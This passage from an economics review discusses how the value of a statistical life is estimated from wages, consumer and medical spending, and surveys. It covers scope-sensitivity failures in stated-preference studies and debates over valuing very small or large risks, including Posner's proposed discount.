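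They take this as evidence that employers' power does not lower the average VSL. That seems fair, but the standard model predicts that poorer people have lower VSLs, and here the lower-paid workers seem to have much higher ones. This may be because the death rates were national. If jobs in concentrated markets are more dangerous than the national average for the same work, the estimated VSLs for those jobs will be too high.

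Other disadvantages do lower the estimates. Cramer and colleagues cite studies in China, Thailand and the United States in which workers earned less extra pay for dangerous work where unemployment was high, and earlier American studies that found lower values for Black workers and Mexican immigrants. Those workers may value their lives as highly as anyone but have worse job offers to choose from.

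### Errors in the fatality data

A death rate for an industry or occupation is a rough guide to any one worker's risk. Random errors of this kind pull the coefficient towards zero, by the factor

(variance of true risk) / (variance of true risk + variance of error)

so if the errors vary as much as the true risks do, the estimated VSL is half what it should be. The errors are not small. When Mellow and Sider compared workers' answers with their employers' in a 1977 survey, the two agreed on the detailed industry 84 percent of the time and on the detailed occupation only 58 percent. Mismatches over industry cut the estimated premium for injury risk by about half.

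Even with perfect records, economists have to decide how finely to divide jobs, whether to include the self-employed and whether to count workers or hours (Scotton, 2013, *New risk rates, inter-industry differentials and the magnitude of VSL estimates*). The source of the records can matter as much. One American review put the VSL at $3.7 million using the labour bureau's older survey and $6.5 million using a separate count from death certificates, both in 2019 dollars.

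Better data should therefore give higher values, and Viscusi's corrected average rises from $8.1 million to $11.4 million for studies that use the post-1992 census. The OECD found the opposite, with an average of $5.3 million for studies that use the census and $9.9 million for those that don't. But it compared one factor at a time across all countries, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

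### Evidence from outside work

Consumers also give up money or time for safety when they pay more for a safer car, fasten a seat belt or change the battery in a smoke detector. These are real choices, like those of workers, but the researcher must guess more of the numbers. Nobody records how long a driver takes to fasten a seat belt or what that time is worth to them, and Banzhaf notes that most reviews leave such studies out for this reason. Viscusi and Aldy thought American estimates from products and housing were similar to those from wages. The OECD's more recent average for consumer studies is much lower, at $3.5 million, and its economists don't know why.

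Estimates from medical spending are lower still. Economists linked survey data on Americans over 66 to their federal records and estimated how much an extra dollar of care raised the chance of survival. A patient who stops spending when another $1,000 would cut the risk of death by 1 in 1,000 has an implied VSL of $1 million. Sicker people spend more and are more likely to die, which can make care look useless or harmful, so the economists used an instrumental variable to isolate differences in spending that were not caused by health. They estimated an average VSL of about $1 million at age 67, with higher values for people who were healthier, richer, better educated or likely to live longer.

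That is less than a tenth of Cramer and colleagues' figure for workers. People aged 67 have fewer years left to live, which may explain some of the gap. Patients also depend on doctors to tell them what a treatment will do, and may have little idea how much their spending improves their chances of survival.

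## Survey answers about one-in-a-million risks

Researchers can infer how people value a risk from wages and purchases only where a market prices that risk. Many regulations deal with risks that no market prices separately, such as germs in tap water, and these are often far smaller than the risks of even the safest jobs. To value them, researchers rely on stated-preference studies, of which there are two main kinds.

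In contingent valuation, the more direct method, researchers either ask for the most a person would pay or name a price and ask whether the person would pay it. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo (2017), in *Peeling back the onion*, surveyed 1,000 French adults about food grown with safer pesticides. Each respondent first saw one extra cost, between €10 and €6,000 a year. Those who accepted it then saw double the price, and those who refused saw half. Someone who accepts €100 but refuses €200 has a maximum between the two, and with enough such answers economists can estimate how this maximum varies across the population.

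In a choice experiment, respondents choose repeatedly between packages. For *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*, Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,299 Poles to choose 12 times between two imaginary heart drugs and no drug. The drugs differed in their annual price and in how many deaths they would prevent per 1,000 people over ten years. The researchers then fitted a model that gives each option a score, which rises with safety and falls with price. Suppose that preventing one more death per 1,000 raises the score by as much as taking 100 zlotys off the annual price. A respondent would then pay 100 zlotys a year for ten years, or 1,000 zlotys in total, to reduce the risk of death by 1 in 1,000, so the VSL is 1 million zlotys.

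Surveys let researchers choose the risk, the disease and the people, none of which they control in wage data. But respondents don't actually pay the amounts they state. To encourage serious answers, researchers often tell respondents that the government will see the results, or warn them that people tend to exaggerate in surveys.

Governments still use such surveys. Britain bases its road-safety value on one, and the OECD combines surveys with wage studies to reach a base VSL of $7.1 million to $8.5 million for high-income countries. *Valuing a reduction in the risk of non-fatal cancer* (Herrera-Araujo, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) used a survey in several countries to produce values for the OECD's work on chemicals.

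### Conveying a tiny probability

Most people have no feel for a probability of 1 in 100,000, so researchers use visual aids, most commonly a grid of squares or dots with a few blacked out to represent deaths. Zawadzki and colleagues showed the average Pole's risk of dying over ten years as 47 black squares in a grid of 1,000. Andersson and Svensson (2007), in *Cognitive Ability and Scale Bias in the Contingent Valuation Method*, used a sheet of graph paper with 10,000 squares. Showing a one-in-a-million risk this way would take a hundred such sheets, with one black square among them.

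Another aid is to express the risk as a number of deaths in a community. Andersson and Svensson told respondents that about eight people a year die on the roads in a city the size of Karlstad, where the survey took place. On this scale, a risk of one in a million is one death a year in a city of a million people.

Researchers also use practice questions. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo first asked people to choose between two kinds of apple, one of which was both safer and cheaper. About a fifth chose the other kind and had to be told of their mistake.

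The evidence that these aids work is mixed. Andersson and Svensson cite a 2001 study by Corso, Hammitt and Graham in which visual aids brought answers closer to what economic theory predicts. But in a survey about surviving cardiac arrest outside hospital, people who saw an array of dots offered less for larger reductions in risk, and people given a community comparison did not offer more. Zawadzki and colleagues told half of their respondents whether they had answered the practice questions correctly, and this made no clear difference to their choices.

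Explaining the risk poorly seems to make survey answers worse. In *Valuing mortality risk reductions*, Navrud, Lindhjem and colleagues (2011) compared surveys from around the world and found that those without a good explanation produced VSLs nearly twice as high, other things equal.

### Why the size of the reduction matters

If respondents hardly notice the size of the risk reduction, the VSL depends mostly on which size the researchers chose to divide by. A person who offers $10 for any small improvement in safety has a VSL of $1 million if the survey asks about a reduction of 1 in 100,000, $10 million if it asks about 1 in a million, and $100 million if it asks about 1 in 10 million.

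Economists test surveys for scope sensitivity, which is how much more people say they would pay for a larger reduction in risk. Sensitivity is weak if the stated amounts rise with the size of the reduction, and strong if they rise nearly in proportion to it, as standard theory predicts for small risks.

Researchers can compare one person's answers about risk reductions of different sizes (a within-sample test), or ask different groups about different reductions and compare the groups' answers (a between-sample test). The between-sample test is harder to pass because people who see several sizes can tell that they ought to pay more for the bigger one. For this reason, an expert panel convened by a US government agency recommended the between-sample test in 1993.

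### Test results

Hammitt and Graham reviewed 25 contingent-valuation studies of health risks in 1999. Andersson and Svensson report that in most of these studies people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk, but in none were the payments nearly proportional to the size of the reduction. Hammitt and Graham also ran their own surveys, in which one group valued a reduction ten times as large as the other group's, and again the payments differed too little. Some later surveys have found near-proportional payments, but they are exceptions.

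*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions from Environmental, Transport, and Health Policies* (Lindhjem, Navrud and colleagues, 2011) provides the largest count, based on about 850 estimates from surveys in 38 countries. Of the estimates tested for weak sensitivity within a sample, 291 out of 318 passed. Only 85 out of 199 passed when the test was between samples.

Herrera-Araujo and colleagues seem to misread the research by Lindhjem and colleagues when they state that fewer than 20 percent of the 405 "studies" it analysed showed even weak sensitivity. In Navrud's presentation of the same research, the 405 are estimates that survived a first screening for quality, and many come from the same surveys. Of these, 297 came from surveys that passed at least one of two kinds of test, and 79 (19.5 percent) came from surveys that passed both. The "fewer than 20 percent" is probably the share that passed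 both.

The correction helps the surveys less than one might expect, because weak sensitivity is an easy standard to meet. Navrud and colleagues estimated how the VSL changes with the size of the risk reduction across all 405 estimates. The elasticity would be zero if payments were proportional to the reduction and −1 if people ignored its size. It was between −0.45 and −0.58, which means people pay only about three times as much for a reduction ten times as large. Surveys that had passed at least one test did hardly better than those that had passed none. For surveys that had passed both, the elasticity was between −0.25 and −0.29, so people paid five or six times as much for a reduction ten times as large.

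### A hundredfold test in Sweden

Andersson, Hole and Svensson (2016), in *Valuation of small and multiple health risks*, ran a between-sample test of choice experiments, which researchers had almost never done. They asked 1,250 Swedes to choose among policies against campylobacter, a bacterium in food and water that makes about 63,000 Swedes ill each year. The policies shown to 1,000 respondents would prevent one, two or four deaths a year nationwide, while those shown to the other 250 would prevent 100, 200 or 400. Sweden had about 9.5 million people, so preventing one death a year lowers each person's risk by roughly 1 in 9.5 million, and preventing 100 lowers it by roughly 1 in 95,000.

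Within each group, people preferred policies that prevented more deaths, so both groups passed the usual test. But the VSL was 4,732 million kronor ($710 million) in the group with small reductions and 70 million kronor ($11 million) in the group with large ones. Spread across the population, these values imply that each person in the small-reduction group would pay about 1,000 kronor a year to prevent two deaths, while each person in the large-reduction group would pay about 1,500 kronor to prevent 200, which is 50% more money for 100 times as many deaths prevented.

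The policies also prevented the same number of cases of illness for both groups. Both groups valued a prevented case at 0.49 million kronor, so one group was not simply more generous than the other.

Campylobacter kills fewer than five Swedes a year, so the researchers could not tell the large-reduction group the true death toll while offering to prevent 400 deaths, and they left the figure out. People in that group may have imagined a wide range of starting risks, although their later comments did not suggest that they found the numbers unreasonable. In theory, the starting risk should barely matter at this scale, and it could hardly explain a 68-fold gap.

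Direct questions did no better. *Sensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation and Discrete Choice Experiments*, a 2018 conference paper, reports answers from another 700 Swedes, who stated the most they would pay for similar policies.

| Survey form | VSL, 1 to 4 fewer deaths a year | VSL, 100 to 400 fewer deaths a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choices | 4,732 million kronor | 70 million kronor | 68 |
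| Direct questions | 3,344 million kronor | 34 million kronor | 98 |

A ratio of 100 would mean that people ignored the number of deaths altogether, and the direct questions produced a ratio very close to that. Preferences also differed with the form of the question. People making choices preferred cleaner water to safer food, while those answering directly preferred safer food.

Choice experiments had a better reputation than direct questions because researchers had mostly tested them within samples, which is the easier test. Both Swedish papers explain why choice experiments pass it with what psychologists call "coherent arbitrariness". A person's first answer may be close to a guess, but later answers stay consistent with it. The answers then seem to reflect firm preferences, even though a different first question would have produced very different values.

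The large-reduction results also raise a doubt about surveys whose results look normal. The researchers chose those reductions to match the ones in Swedish road-safety surveys, and their VSLs fell within the range from those surveys. People may value safety from bacteria and from cars about equally. Or, as the 2018 paper suggests, they may have a certain amount to spare for safety and offer it whatever the question. In that case, similar surveys agree because each VSL is a similar payment divided by a similar risk reduction.

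### The influence of the listed prices

Researchers also choose the prices in a choice experiment, and respondents might take these as a hint about what the good is worth. Zawadzki and colleagues tested this by giving their three groups different price lists, which ran from 50 to 300, 100 to 600, and 200 to 1,200 zlotys a year. The average VSLs were 1.02 million, 0.91 million and 1.13 million zlotys, respectively.

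The largest gap is about 25 percent, which is small given that the prices on the highest list were four times those on the lowest. The gap could easily be due to chance. But the 95 percent interval for the group with the highest prices runs from 0.67 million to 1.72 million zlotys, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

Scope was a problem here too. The VSL was 16 to 25 percent lower when the researchers calculated it from a drug that prevented three extra deaths per 1,000 rather than one. This comparison understates the problem, because both calculations start from the weakest drug and leave out the step from no drug to that one. In the group with the lowest prices, that step added an average of 4.45 points to the model's score, while going from one death prevented to two added only 1.97. People seem to have valued having any drug at all much more than how well it worked.

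### Respondents who give coherent answers

Defenders of surveys reply that an average mixes careful answers with careless ones. If the careful respondents would pay in proportion to the reduction in risk, researchers could use only their answers.

Some evidence supports this. Hammitt and Graham found that people who were more confident in their answers came closer to proportionality, and two later studies could not reject proportionality among respondents who were better informed or more confident. But when Hammitt and Graham kept only respondents who had answered a probability question correctly, it made no difference.

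Andersson and Svensson tested understanding more thoroughly by giving 200 Swedish students 17 questions on logic, probability and arithmetic. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 kronor together, and the bat costs 100 kronor more than the ball. Ninety percent got the price of the ball wrong, and nearly all of them said 10 kronor instead of 5. The students then said how much they would pay to use bus companies that lowered their risk of death by 4 in 100,000 and by 6 in 100,000.

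Payments should have been about 1.5 times as high for the larger reduction, and the average ratio was 1.58. The average was close because answers that were far too high cancelled out answers that were too low. Only 14 percent of the students gave a ratio of exactly 1.5, and 36.5 percent showed no sensitivity to the size of the reduction.

Students with better test scores did do better, with 77 percent offering more for the larger reduction, compared with 59 percent of the lower scorers. The ratio of the higher scorers' two offers differed from the proportional value of 1.5 by an average of 0.38, compared with 0.57 for the lower scorers. A student who ignored the size of the reduction and offered the same amount twice would differ by 0.5, so by this measure even the higher scorers were not much closer to proportionality. Keeping only high scorers would also leave a sample that no longer represents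 the public.

Latent-class analysis avoids a hard cut-off. The researcher assumes that the answers come from a few hidden groups with different patterns of payment, then estimates those patterns and each person's probability of belonging to each group. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo applied it to their French survey, in which the safer food lowered the risk of a fatal disease by 1 or 2 in 10,000 a year.

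A conventional analysis of that survey, based mainly on each person's first answer, found that doubling the risk reduction raised payments by about 60 percent. This looked acceptable because the difference from 100 percent was not statistically significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that it was also compatible with a rise of less than 10 percent.

The latent-class analysis sorted the answers into three groups. In the first, with 29 percent of the answers, the amount hardly depended on the size of the risk reduction. Another 29 percent implied payments of more than €200,000 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000, far more than those respondents earned. The remaining 42 percent were roughly proportional to the size of the reduction and gave a VSL of about €2 million for the respondents themselves and about €6 million for a child. Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo suggest using the values from this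 last group for the whole population.

This is the best defence of the surveys, and it also shows how much a plausible average can hide. But even the coherent group failed one of the researchers' checks, because its members would pay no more to protect their whole household than themselves. Its average payment was €261 but its median was €31, so a VSL based on the median would be about an eighth as large. People who had passed the apple question were no more likely to belong to this group, and were more likely to belong to the group that ignored the size of the risk reduction.

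The method did not resolve the problem in the Swedish choice experiment either. Andersson and colleagues found two classes of people in each group, one more concerned about risk than the other. The less concerned class in the small-reduction group still had a VSL 13 times that of the more concerned class in the large-reduction group, so different mixes of the two types could not explain the gap between the groups.

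Hammitt and Herrera-Araujo also propose a simple check, the scope-revealing VSL, which divides the difference between two payments by the difference between the two risk reductions. Suppose a person offers €400 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and €540 for 2 in 10,000. The ordinary VSL is €4 million or €2.7 million, depending on which answer the researcher uses, and the scope-revealing VSL is €1.4 million. It is zero for someone who offers the same amount both times. In the conventional analysis of all the French answers, calculating the VSL this way lowered the median from €4.9 million to €2.2 million.

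### Asking about risks in whole percentages

Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking people about risk reductions of one or more percentage points, which could help if tiny probabilities are the problem. They cite an experiment in which people understood cancer risks of around 1 in 100 better than risks of around 1 in 1,000, and remembered them better three weeks later.

For reductions this large, payments are no longer nearly proportional even in theory, so dividing the payment by the reduction would give too low a VSL. The proposed correction uses three pieces of information about the payment C:

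VSL = (∂C/∂θ + ∂C/∂q) / (1 − ∂C/∂W)

Here θ is the size of the reduction, q is the starting risk and W is wealth, and each term is the rate at which the payment changes as one of these rises. In an invented example, people would pay $30,000 more for each extra percentage point of reduction, $2,000 more for each extra point of starting risk, and 20 cents more for each extra dollar of wealth. The first two amounts are $3 million and $0.2 million per unit of probability. The VSL is their sum, $3.2 million, divided by 0.8, or $4 million.

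Herrera-Araujo and colleagues tried the method on 1,000 simulated surveys of 5,000 imaginary people each. Without the correction, the estimated VSL was 30 to 37 percent too low, and with it they recovered the true value. This confirms the algebra, but the imaginary people all followed the standard model, apart from random noise, and never lost track of the size of a risk, which real respondents might do.

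A real survey would also have to vary the starting risk from person to person and ask people to pay a sizeable share of their income, a request many may refuse to take seriously. People often give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and the correction does not remove this distortion. The idea is promising, mainly because an error of a third is small compared with the errors in the Swedish experiment, but it needs to be tested on real people.

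### How far to trust a value for one in a million

The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Environment, Health and Transport Policies* (2012) drew on the survey database of Lindhjem and colleagues and concluded that income and the size of the risk reduction had the strongest effects on the VSL. In theory, income should matter, but the size of the reduction should have little effect when reductions are small. Navrud and colleagues suggest basing a standard VSL on reductions of about 1 in 10,000 a year and checking the result against surveys about risks closer in size to the one being valued.

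That check would fail badly for a risk of one in a million. The elasticities that Navrud and colleagues found imply that the VSL becomes 8 to 14 times as large when the risk reduction shrinks from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A survey that gave a VSL of $5 million for the larger reduction would give about $40 million to $70 million for the smaller one. Even among surveys that passed both kinds of scope test, the VSL would roughly triple or quadruple.

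Part of the trouble is that the right answers are so small. Someone with a VSL of $10 million should offer $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $1 to remove a one-in-ten-million risk. People round their answers, and few would tell a researcher that a life-saving policy is worth only a dollar to them. Better grids and practice questions are unlikely to fix this.

A VSL taken directly from questions about one-in-a-million risks could be wrong by a factor of ten, most likely on the high side. Surveys about 1-in-10,000 risks are considerably more reliable, though they could easily be off by a factor of two or three in either direction. An agency that values a one-in-a-million reduction in risk at about $10 per person is extrapolating from larger risks in surveys and workplaces, on the theory that willingness to pay is proportional to the size of the reduction. People's survey answers about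 one-in-a-million risks do not confirm the $10 figure.

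## Whether value stays proportional to the size of the risk

The theory behind that $10 figure predicts that people will pay the same amount per unit of risk when risks are tiny, and less per unit as risks become large, because they run out of money. But some writers think tiny risks should be valued at a much lower rate, and people who misjudge small probabilities may in practice value them at a much higher one.

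### What people would pay to remove a large risk

Economists call a change in risk non-marginal if paying for it would use up a substantial share of a person's means. Hammitt calculated payments for such changes by imagining that a person buys safety in tiny slices, each at the current VSL, which falls as the person becomes poorer and safer. The next slice, dδ, costs

V0 × s0/(s0 + δ) × (w/w0)^γ × dδ

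Here V0 is the starting VSL, s0 is the starting chance of surviving the year, and w0 is the starting wealth. The total gain in survival so far is δ, the remaining wealth is w, and γ is the wealth elasticity of VSL. The fraction s0/(s0 + δ) is the full dead-anyway effect, which assumes the person gets no benefit from leaving extra money to heirs.

When γ is 1, the slices add up to a simple formula for the wealth left after a total gain of δ:

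w(δ) = w0 / (1 + δ/s0)^(s0·V0/w0)

The most the person would pay is w0 − w(δ). For Hammitt's illustrative person (wealth of $60,000, a 99 percent chance of survival and a VSL of $10 million), the exponent is 0.99 × 10,000,000 / 60,000, or 165. With an exponent that large, the person would pay about 15 percent of their remaining wealth for each 1 in 1,000 increase in the chance of survival. They would pay $9,210 for the first increase, about $7,800 for the second, and $48,600 for ten together.

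The table gives Hammitt's results for three elasticities, next to the sums that strict proportionality would require.

| Reduction in risk | Proportional payment | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

In the bottom row, the person pays to remove their entire risk of dying that year. With an elasticity of 1, they pay an average of $4.86 million per expected death, about half the starting VSL. Nearly all of the fall comes from the loss of wealth, since taking the dead-anyway effect out of the formula raises the payment by only about $100.

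Hammitt emphasises that the rate falls slowly. Even at an elasticity of 10, far above existing estimates, the person would pay more than a quarter of their wealth to remove a 1 in 100 risk. Viscusi had earlier found a slow decline too, using a different utility function. In his calculation, someone with an income of $27,200 and a VSL of $7 million would pay $5,825, more than a fifth of their income, to remove a risk of 9 in 10,000. That rate is only 8 percent below the VSL.

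Hammitt finds the $9,000 payment conceivable and the $48,600 payment implausible. American households with an average income of about $62,000 before tax spend about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food. Someone who paid $48,600 out of $60,000 would have $11,400 left, less than these households spend on housing.

One possible explanation is that the elasticity rises sharply as the payments grow. Hammitt connects this with mental accounting, the economist Richard Thaler's term for the way people divide their money into separate budgets and are reluctant to move money between them. Someone who allots a fifth of their income to safety will not pay more than that, however large the reduction in risk. This fits Beattie and colleagues' 1998 suggestion that many survey respondents simply name a sum that would not disturb their usual spending and saving.

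The other possibility is that the formula is right, and people would spend almost everything they have to remove a risk of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The evidence for this is thin. Hammitt cites an estimate that medical spending accounts for more than 60 percent of personal bankruptcies in the United States, but patients who learn the price after treatment have not really chosen to pay it. In a 2018 survey by Shrime and colleagues, Americans imagined that they had a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of avoiding bankruptcy. On average, they valued an increase in the chance of a cure five times as highly as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent. The largest group, 31 percent, cared only about the cure, while 9 percent cared only about solvency. Another 11 percent illogically preferred either one alone to having both.

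The chances in that survey ran from 10 to 90 percent, so its results apply more to dying patients than to healthy people who face a risk of 1 in 100. Hammitt's formula also gives very large payments for the dying. With a 50 percent chance of survival and an elasticity of 1, the person would pay $57,700 to improve that chance by one percentage point and almost the full $60,000 to improve it by ten. For a healthy household, $48,600 is probably too high, but nobody has good evidence of how much lower the figure should be.

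Payments this large would also increase other risks of death, since poorer people tend to die younger. Viscusi estimated that people spend roughly ten cents of each extra dollar on reducing their own risk of death. Someone who pays the most they are willing to for protection from one hazard therefore spends less on protection from others, so their total risk falls by only about nine-tenths of the reduction they paid for. Hammitt expects this offset to be larger when the payment is a big share of wealth.

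### What people would accept to bear a large risk

A person's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can demand. *Life and Death Choices* illustrates this with two imaginary encounters. In one, a person hands over $1,000 to be left alive. In the other, a rich benefactor offers the person's estate $10 billion in exchange for their life, and the person accepts so that their spouse and children will be wealthy. The two prices for the same life differ by a factor of ten million.

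Hammitt's formula also covers increases in risk, for which δ is negative. The following sums are calculated from the formula and do not appear in his table. With an elasticity of 1, the same person would need about $1,008 to accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, almost the same as the $992 they would pay to remove a risk of that size. For 1 in 1,000, they would need about $10,900, compared with the $9,210 they would pay. For 1 in 100, they would need about $260,000, more than five times the $48,600 they would pay.

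These larger sums deserve little trust. Economists estimate the elasticity mostly by comparing people with different incomes, but the calculation assumes that the same elasticity holds as one person's wealth rises from $60,000 to $320,000. For an extra risk of 1 in 10, the formula gives about $2.6 trillion in compensation. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, which is typical of many surveys, the compensation for a 1 in 100 risk is about $143,000. At 3, no finite sum is enough for any risk above about 3 in 1,000.

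The direction of the gap between what people would pay to avoid a risk and what they would accept to bear it is much more certain than its size. As people accept more risk for more money, each extra dollar is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so they demand a higher price for each further increase in risk. For a risk of 1 in 100, the choice between these two measures can matter more than the choice between rival estimates of the VSL.

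### Posner's $50,000 life

For extremely small risks, the American judge Richard Posner proposed drastically reducing the value of a life. His 2004 book *Catastrophe* considers a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. A few people feared that collisions there could start a chain reaction and compress the Earth into a ball of strange matter about 100 metres across. Physicists thought this extraordinarily unlikely.

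Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reconstructs Posner's cost-benefit analysis of the accelerator. Wage studies value a life at around $5 million, but Posner used $50,000 because the probability of disaster was so small. He multiplied this by six billion people and doubled the result to allow for future generations, which gave $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year for ten years, so the expected loss was $500 million. The accelerator's benefits of $2.1 billion exceeded its costs of $1.7 billion by only $400 million, leaving a net expected loss of $100 million.

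Johnson shows how fragile this is by changing two of the guesses. With $35,000 per life and benefits of $350 million a year instead of $250 million, the project has a net benefit of $1.1 billion. Restoring the ordinary $5 million per life has a much larger effect. The loss of everyone alive is then valued at $30 quadrillion, and multiplying that by Posner's probability gives an expected loss of $30 billion before discounting, even with nothing added for future generations.

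Johnson's main objection is that the value of a life does not depend on the probability of losing it. He imagines a peach with a one in a billion chance of carrying lethal bacteria. The peach either carries them or it doesn't, and a person who dies from eating it loses as much as if the odds had been one in three. Johnson concludes that people who demand disproportionately little to bear very small risks are being irrational, and he sees no reason to build that irrationality into the calculations.

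Johnson's objection would also count against rational choices, because the rate at which people exchange money for safety can change without any change in how bad it is to die. In Hammitt's example, a rational person's rate falls by half when the risk reduction grows to 1 in 100. Johnson needs to explain why the rate should not also fall for tiny risks.

Posner argued by analogy that since willingness to pay is not proportional to risk for large risks, it might not be proportional for tiny ones either. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) replies that consistent models of choice rule out this departure for tiny risks, even though they produce it for large ones. In those models, the value of a life settles to a constant for all risks below some level, typically around 1 in 1,000. Hammitt's formula shows the same pattern. The average rate of payment is $9.92 million per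 expected death for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 and within 0.1% of $10 million for a reduction of 1 in a million, and it barely changes for smaller reductions.

Parson also finds Posner's other two arguments unconvincing. One is that studies of people's actual choices do not cover such small risks. But even at $5 million per life, a one-in-a-million risk is worth only $5, so it is hard to see how anyone could detect its value in wages or prices, and the lack of data is not evidence that the value is lower. Posner also cited research showing that people ignore small risks. Parson notes that people tend to exaggerate small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and the risk of a physics experiment ending the world seems to be all three. The surveys in the previous section, though unreliable, are also evidence against Posner's view, since the VSL they imply rises as the risk gets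 smaller.

The adjustment has a strange result in Posner's own book, where losing a quarter of humanity comes out five times as bad as losing all of it. He applied the adjustment to probabilities below 1 in a million, which included that of a ten-kilometre asteroid that would kill everyone. A two-kilometre asteroid had an annual probability of about 1 in 250,000, so he made no adjustment and valued each of its 1.5 billion victims at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion.

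Posner used the low value to give the accelerator the benefit of the doubt. Parson observes that Posner used it only to set a lower limit on the damage, and that a conventional value would strengthen his case for more protection. For the accelerator, the probability was a bigger problem than the value of a life. The Brookhaven assessment's upper limits alone, as Parson reports them, ran from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion a year, depending on the assumptions.

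### Acting as if the odds were different

Proportionality could also fail because of the decision weights that people seem to use in place of probabilities. In Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2005), in *Willingness to pay for reductions in health risks when probabilities are distorted*, the VSL formula changes to allow for this. The model, known as rank-dependent utility, replaces the chance of survival s with a weight π(s):

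VSL = π′(s)·(ua − ud) / [π(s)·ua′ + (1 − π(s))·ud′]

The new term π′(s) is the slope of the weighting curve, or how fast the weight rises as the chance of survival rises. If people weight each probability at its actual value, the slope is 1 and the formula reduces to the standard one.

In experiments, the probability weighting curve usually looks like a back-to-front S. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with the switch at about 30 to 40 percent. They respond strongly to a change from 95 percent to certainty, and much less to a change from 55 to 60 percent. Since most people have a high chance of surviving the year, they are on the steep part of the curve near certainty. Using weights from an earlier experiment on health choices, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt calculate a slope of about 3.8 for someone with a 0.5 percent risk of death, which would make that person's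 VSL almost four times what it would be without the distortion. They advise caution about the figure because the experiment had not used probabilities that small.

A steep slope also makes valuations unstable, since it magnifies small errors in measuring how much money matters to people. Probability weighting can also explain why people in a 1987 study by Smith and Desvousges paid less for a reduction in risk when they were in greater danger, because the weighting curve flattens as a person moves away from certainty, and this can outweigh the dead-anyway effect.

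A higher VSL is not in itself a departure from proportionality. That depends on how steeply the curve bends near certainty. One common version, devised by the economist Drazen Prelec, is

π(s) = exp(−a·(−ln s)^b)

where b is less than 1 for a curve of the usual shape. Take a = 1 and b = 0.5 purely for illustration. A person who faces a single danger of 1 in 10,000 then acts as if it were about 1 in 100, and treats a danger of 1 in a million as if it were 1 in 1,000. To remove the danger completely, they would pay only about ten times as much in the first case as in the second, although the risk is 100 times as large. This is close to the pattern that Navrud and colleagues found across surveys, in which people paid about three times as much for ten times the safety. It doesn't follow that probability weighting causes that pattern, because rounding and inattention would produce something similar.

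The result also depends on people considering each danger in isolation. Everyone faces many other risks, which add up to 1 in 100 a year for Hammitt's illustrative person. If people judged each small danger as an addition to that total, they would use only a very short, almost straight stretch of the curve. Their VSL would be too high, but their payments would still be nearly proportional to the size of the risk.

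People may also err in the opposite direction and treat a very small chance as zero. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues cite research from the 1970s suggesting that people ignore some dangers because they fall below a threshold of concern. Someone who does this has a VSL of zero for risks under the threshold. Probability weighting therefore doesn't predict whether the value of a one-in-ten-million risk will be too high or too low, and experiments with probabilities of a few percent can't show which it will be.

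### Splitting one risk into many

Any rule that values tiny risks at a special rate needs a definition of a single risk, because the same danger can be counted as one larger risk or many tiny ones. Construction workers in the early 1990s had a fatality rate of 13.4 per 100,000 a year. At $5 million per expected death, a year of that risk is valued at $670. Spread over 250 working days, it comes to about 1 in 1.9 million per day. An analyst who applied Posner's rule to each day separately would use $50,000 per expected death instead, and would value the year's risk at $6.70.

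Overweighting small risks causes the reverse problem. Suppose a contaminant in a town's water gives each resident a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, and a laboratory then discovers that it is really twenty chemicals, each with a risk of 1 in 2 million. The total risk is unchanged, but with the illustrative weighting curve above, residents who consider the chemicals one at a time will pay about four and a half times as much in total to remove them.

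Philosophers have found the same difficulty with ignoring remote possibilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that people who disregard every possibility below some threshold probability will choose differently depending on how someone describes the world. They will also be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both are below the threshold. Posner's rule shrinks the value of tiny risks without eliminating it, so it avoids this indifference, but people who follow it will still choose differently depending on the description.

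*Thinking about the indeterminate*, another review of Posner's book, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes people's well-documented tendency to view decisions in isolation and so miss how small risks add up. A rule that discounts each tiny risk would build that tendency into policy.

Applying special rates only to a person's total risk would avoid arbitrary divisions, but the low rate would almost never apply because almost everyone's total risk is far above 1 in a million a year. If paying for one reduction barely affects what a person can afford for the next, proportionality is the only rule, apart from some very peculiar ones, that gives the same total value however someone divides the risk.

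Hammitt's payments for large risks pass this test even though they are not proportional. Ten successive reductions of 1 in 1,000 cost $48,600 in total, the same as a single reduction of 1 in 100, because the person buys each one with the money left over from the last. The person pays less for each reduction because they are getting poorer. Paying to reduce a tiny risk does not make anyone noticeably poorer, so a different rate can only come from how the danger is described.

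### Whether policy should follow people's preferences

Even if disproportionate preferences are inconsistent, it is debatable whether a government should overrule them. The argument for using willingness to pay is that people are the proper judges of what safety is worth to them. An official who accepts their judgement about a risk of 1 in 10,000 but rejects it for a risk of 1 in a million is choosing which of their preferences to count. The philosopher Wolff asks whether there is any reason to think the value one person places on preventing a fatality should be the same for risks of different sizes. For example, people might reasonably pay extra to eliminate a danger because they can then stop thinking about it.

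Johnson, by contrast, opposes adjusting the value of life to match people's reactions. He thinks a great advantage of cost-benefit analysis is that it gives decisions some protection from irrationality, and that the adjustment loses this advantage. Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt are more measured, but they also treat the effects of probability weighting as biases. They point out that measuring willingness to pay is descriptive, so it captures people's mistakes along with their values.

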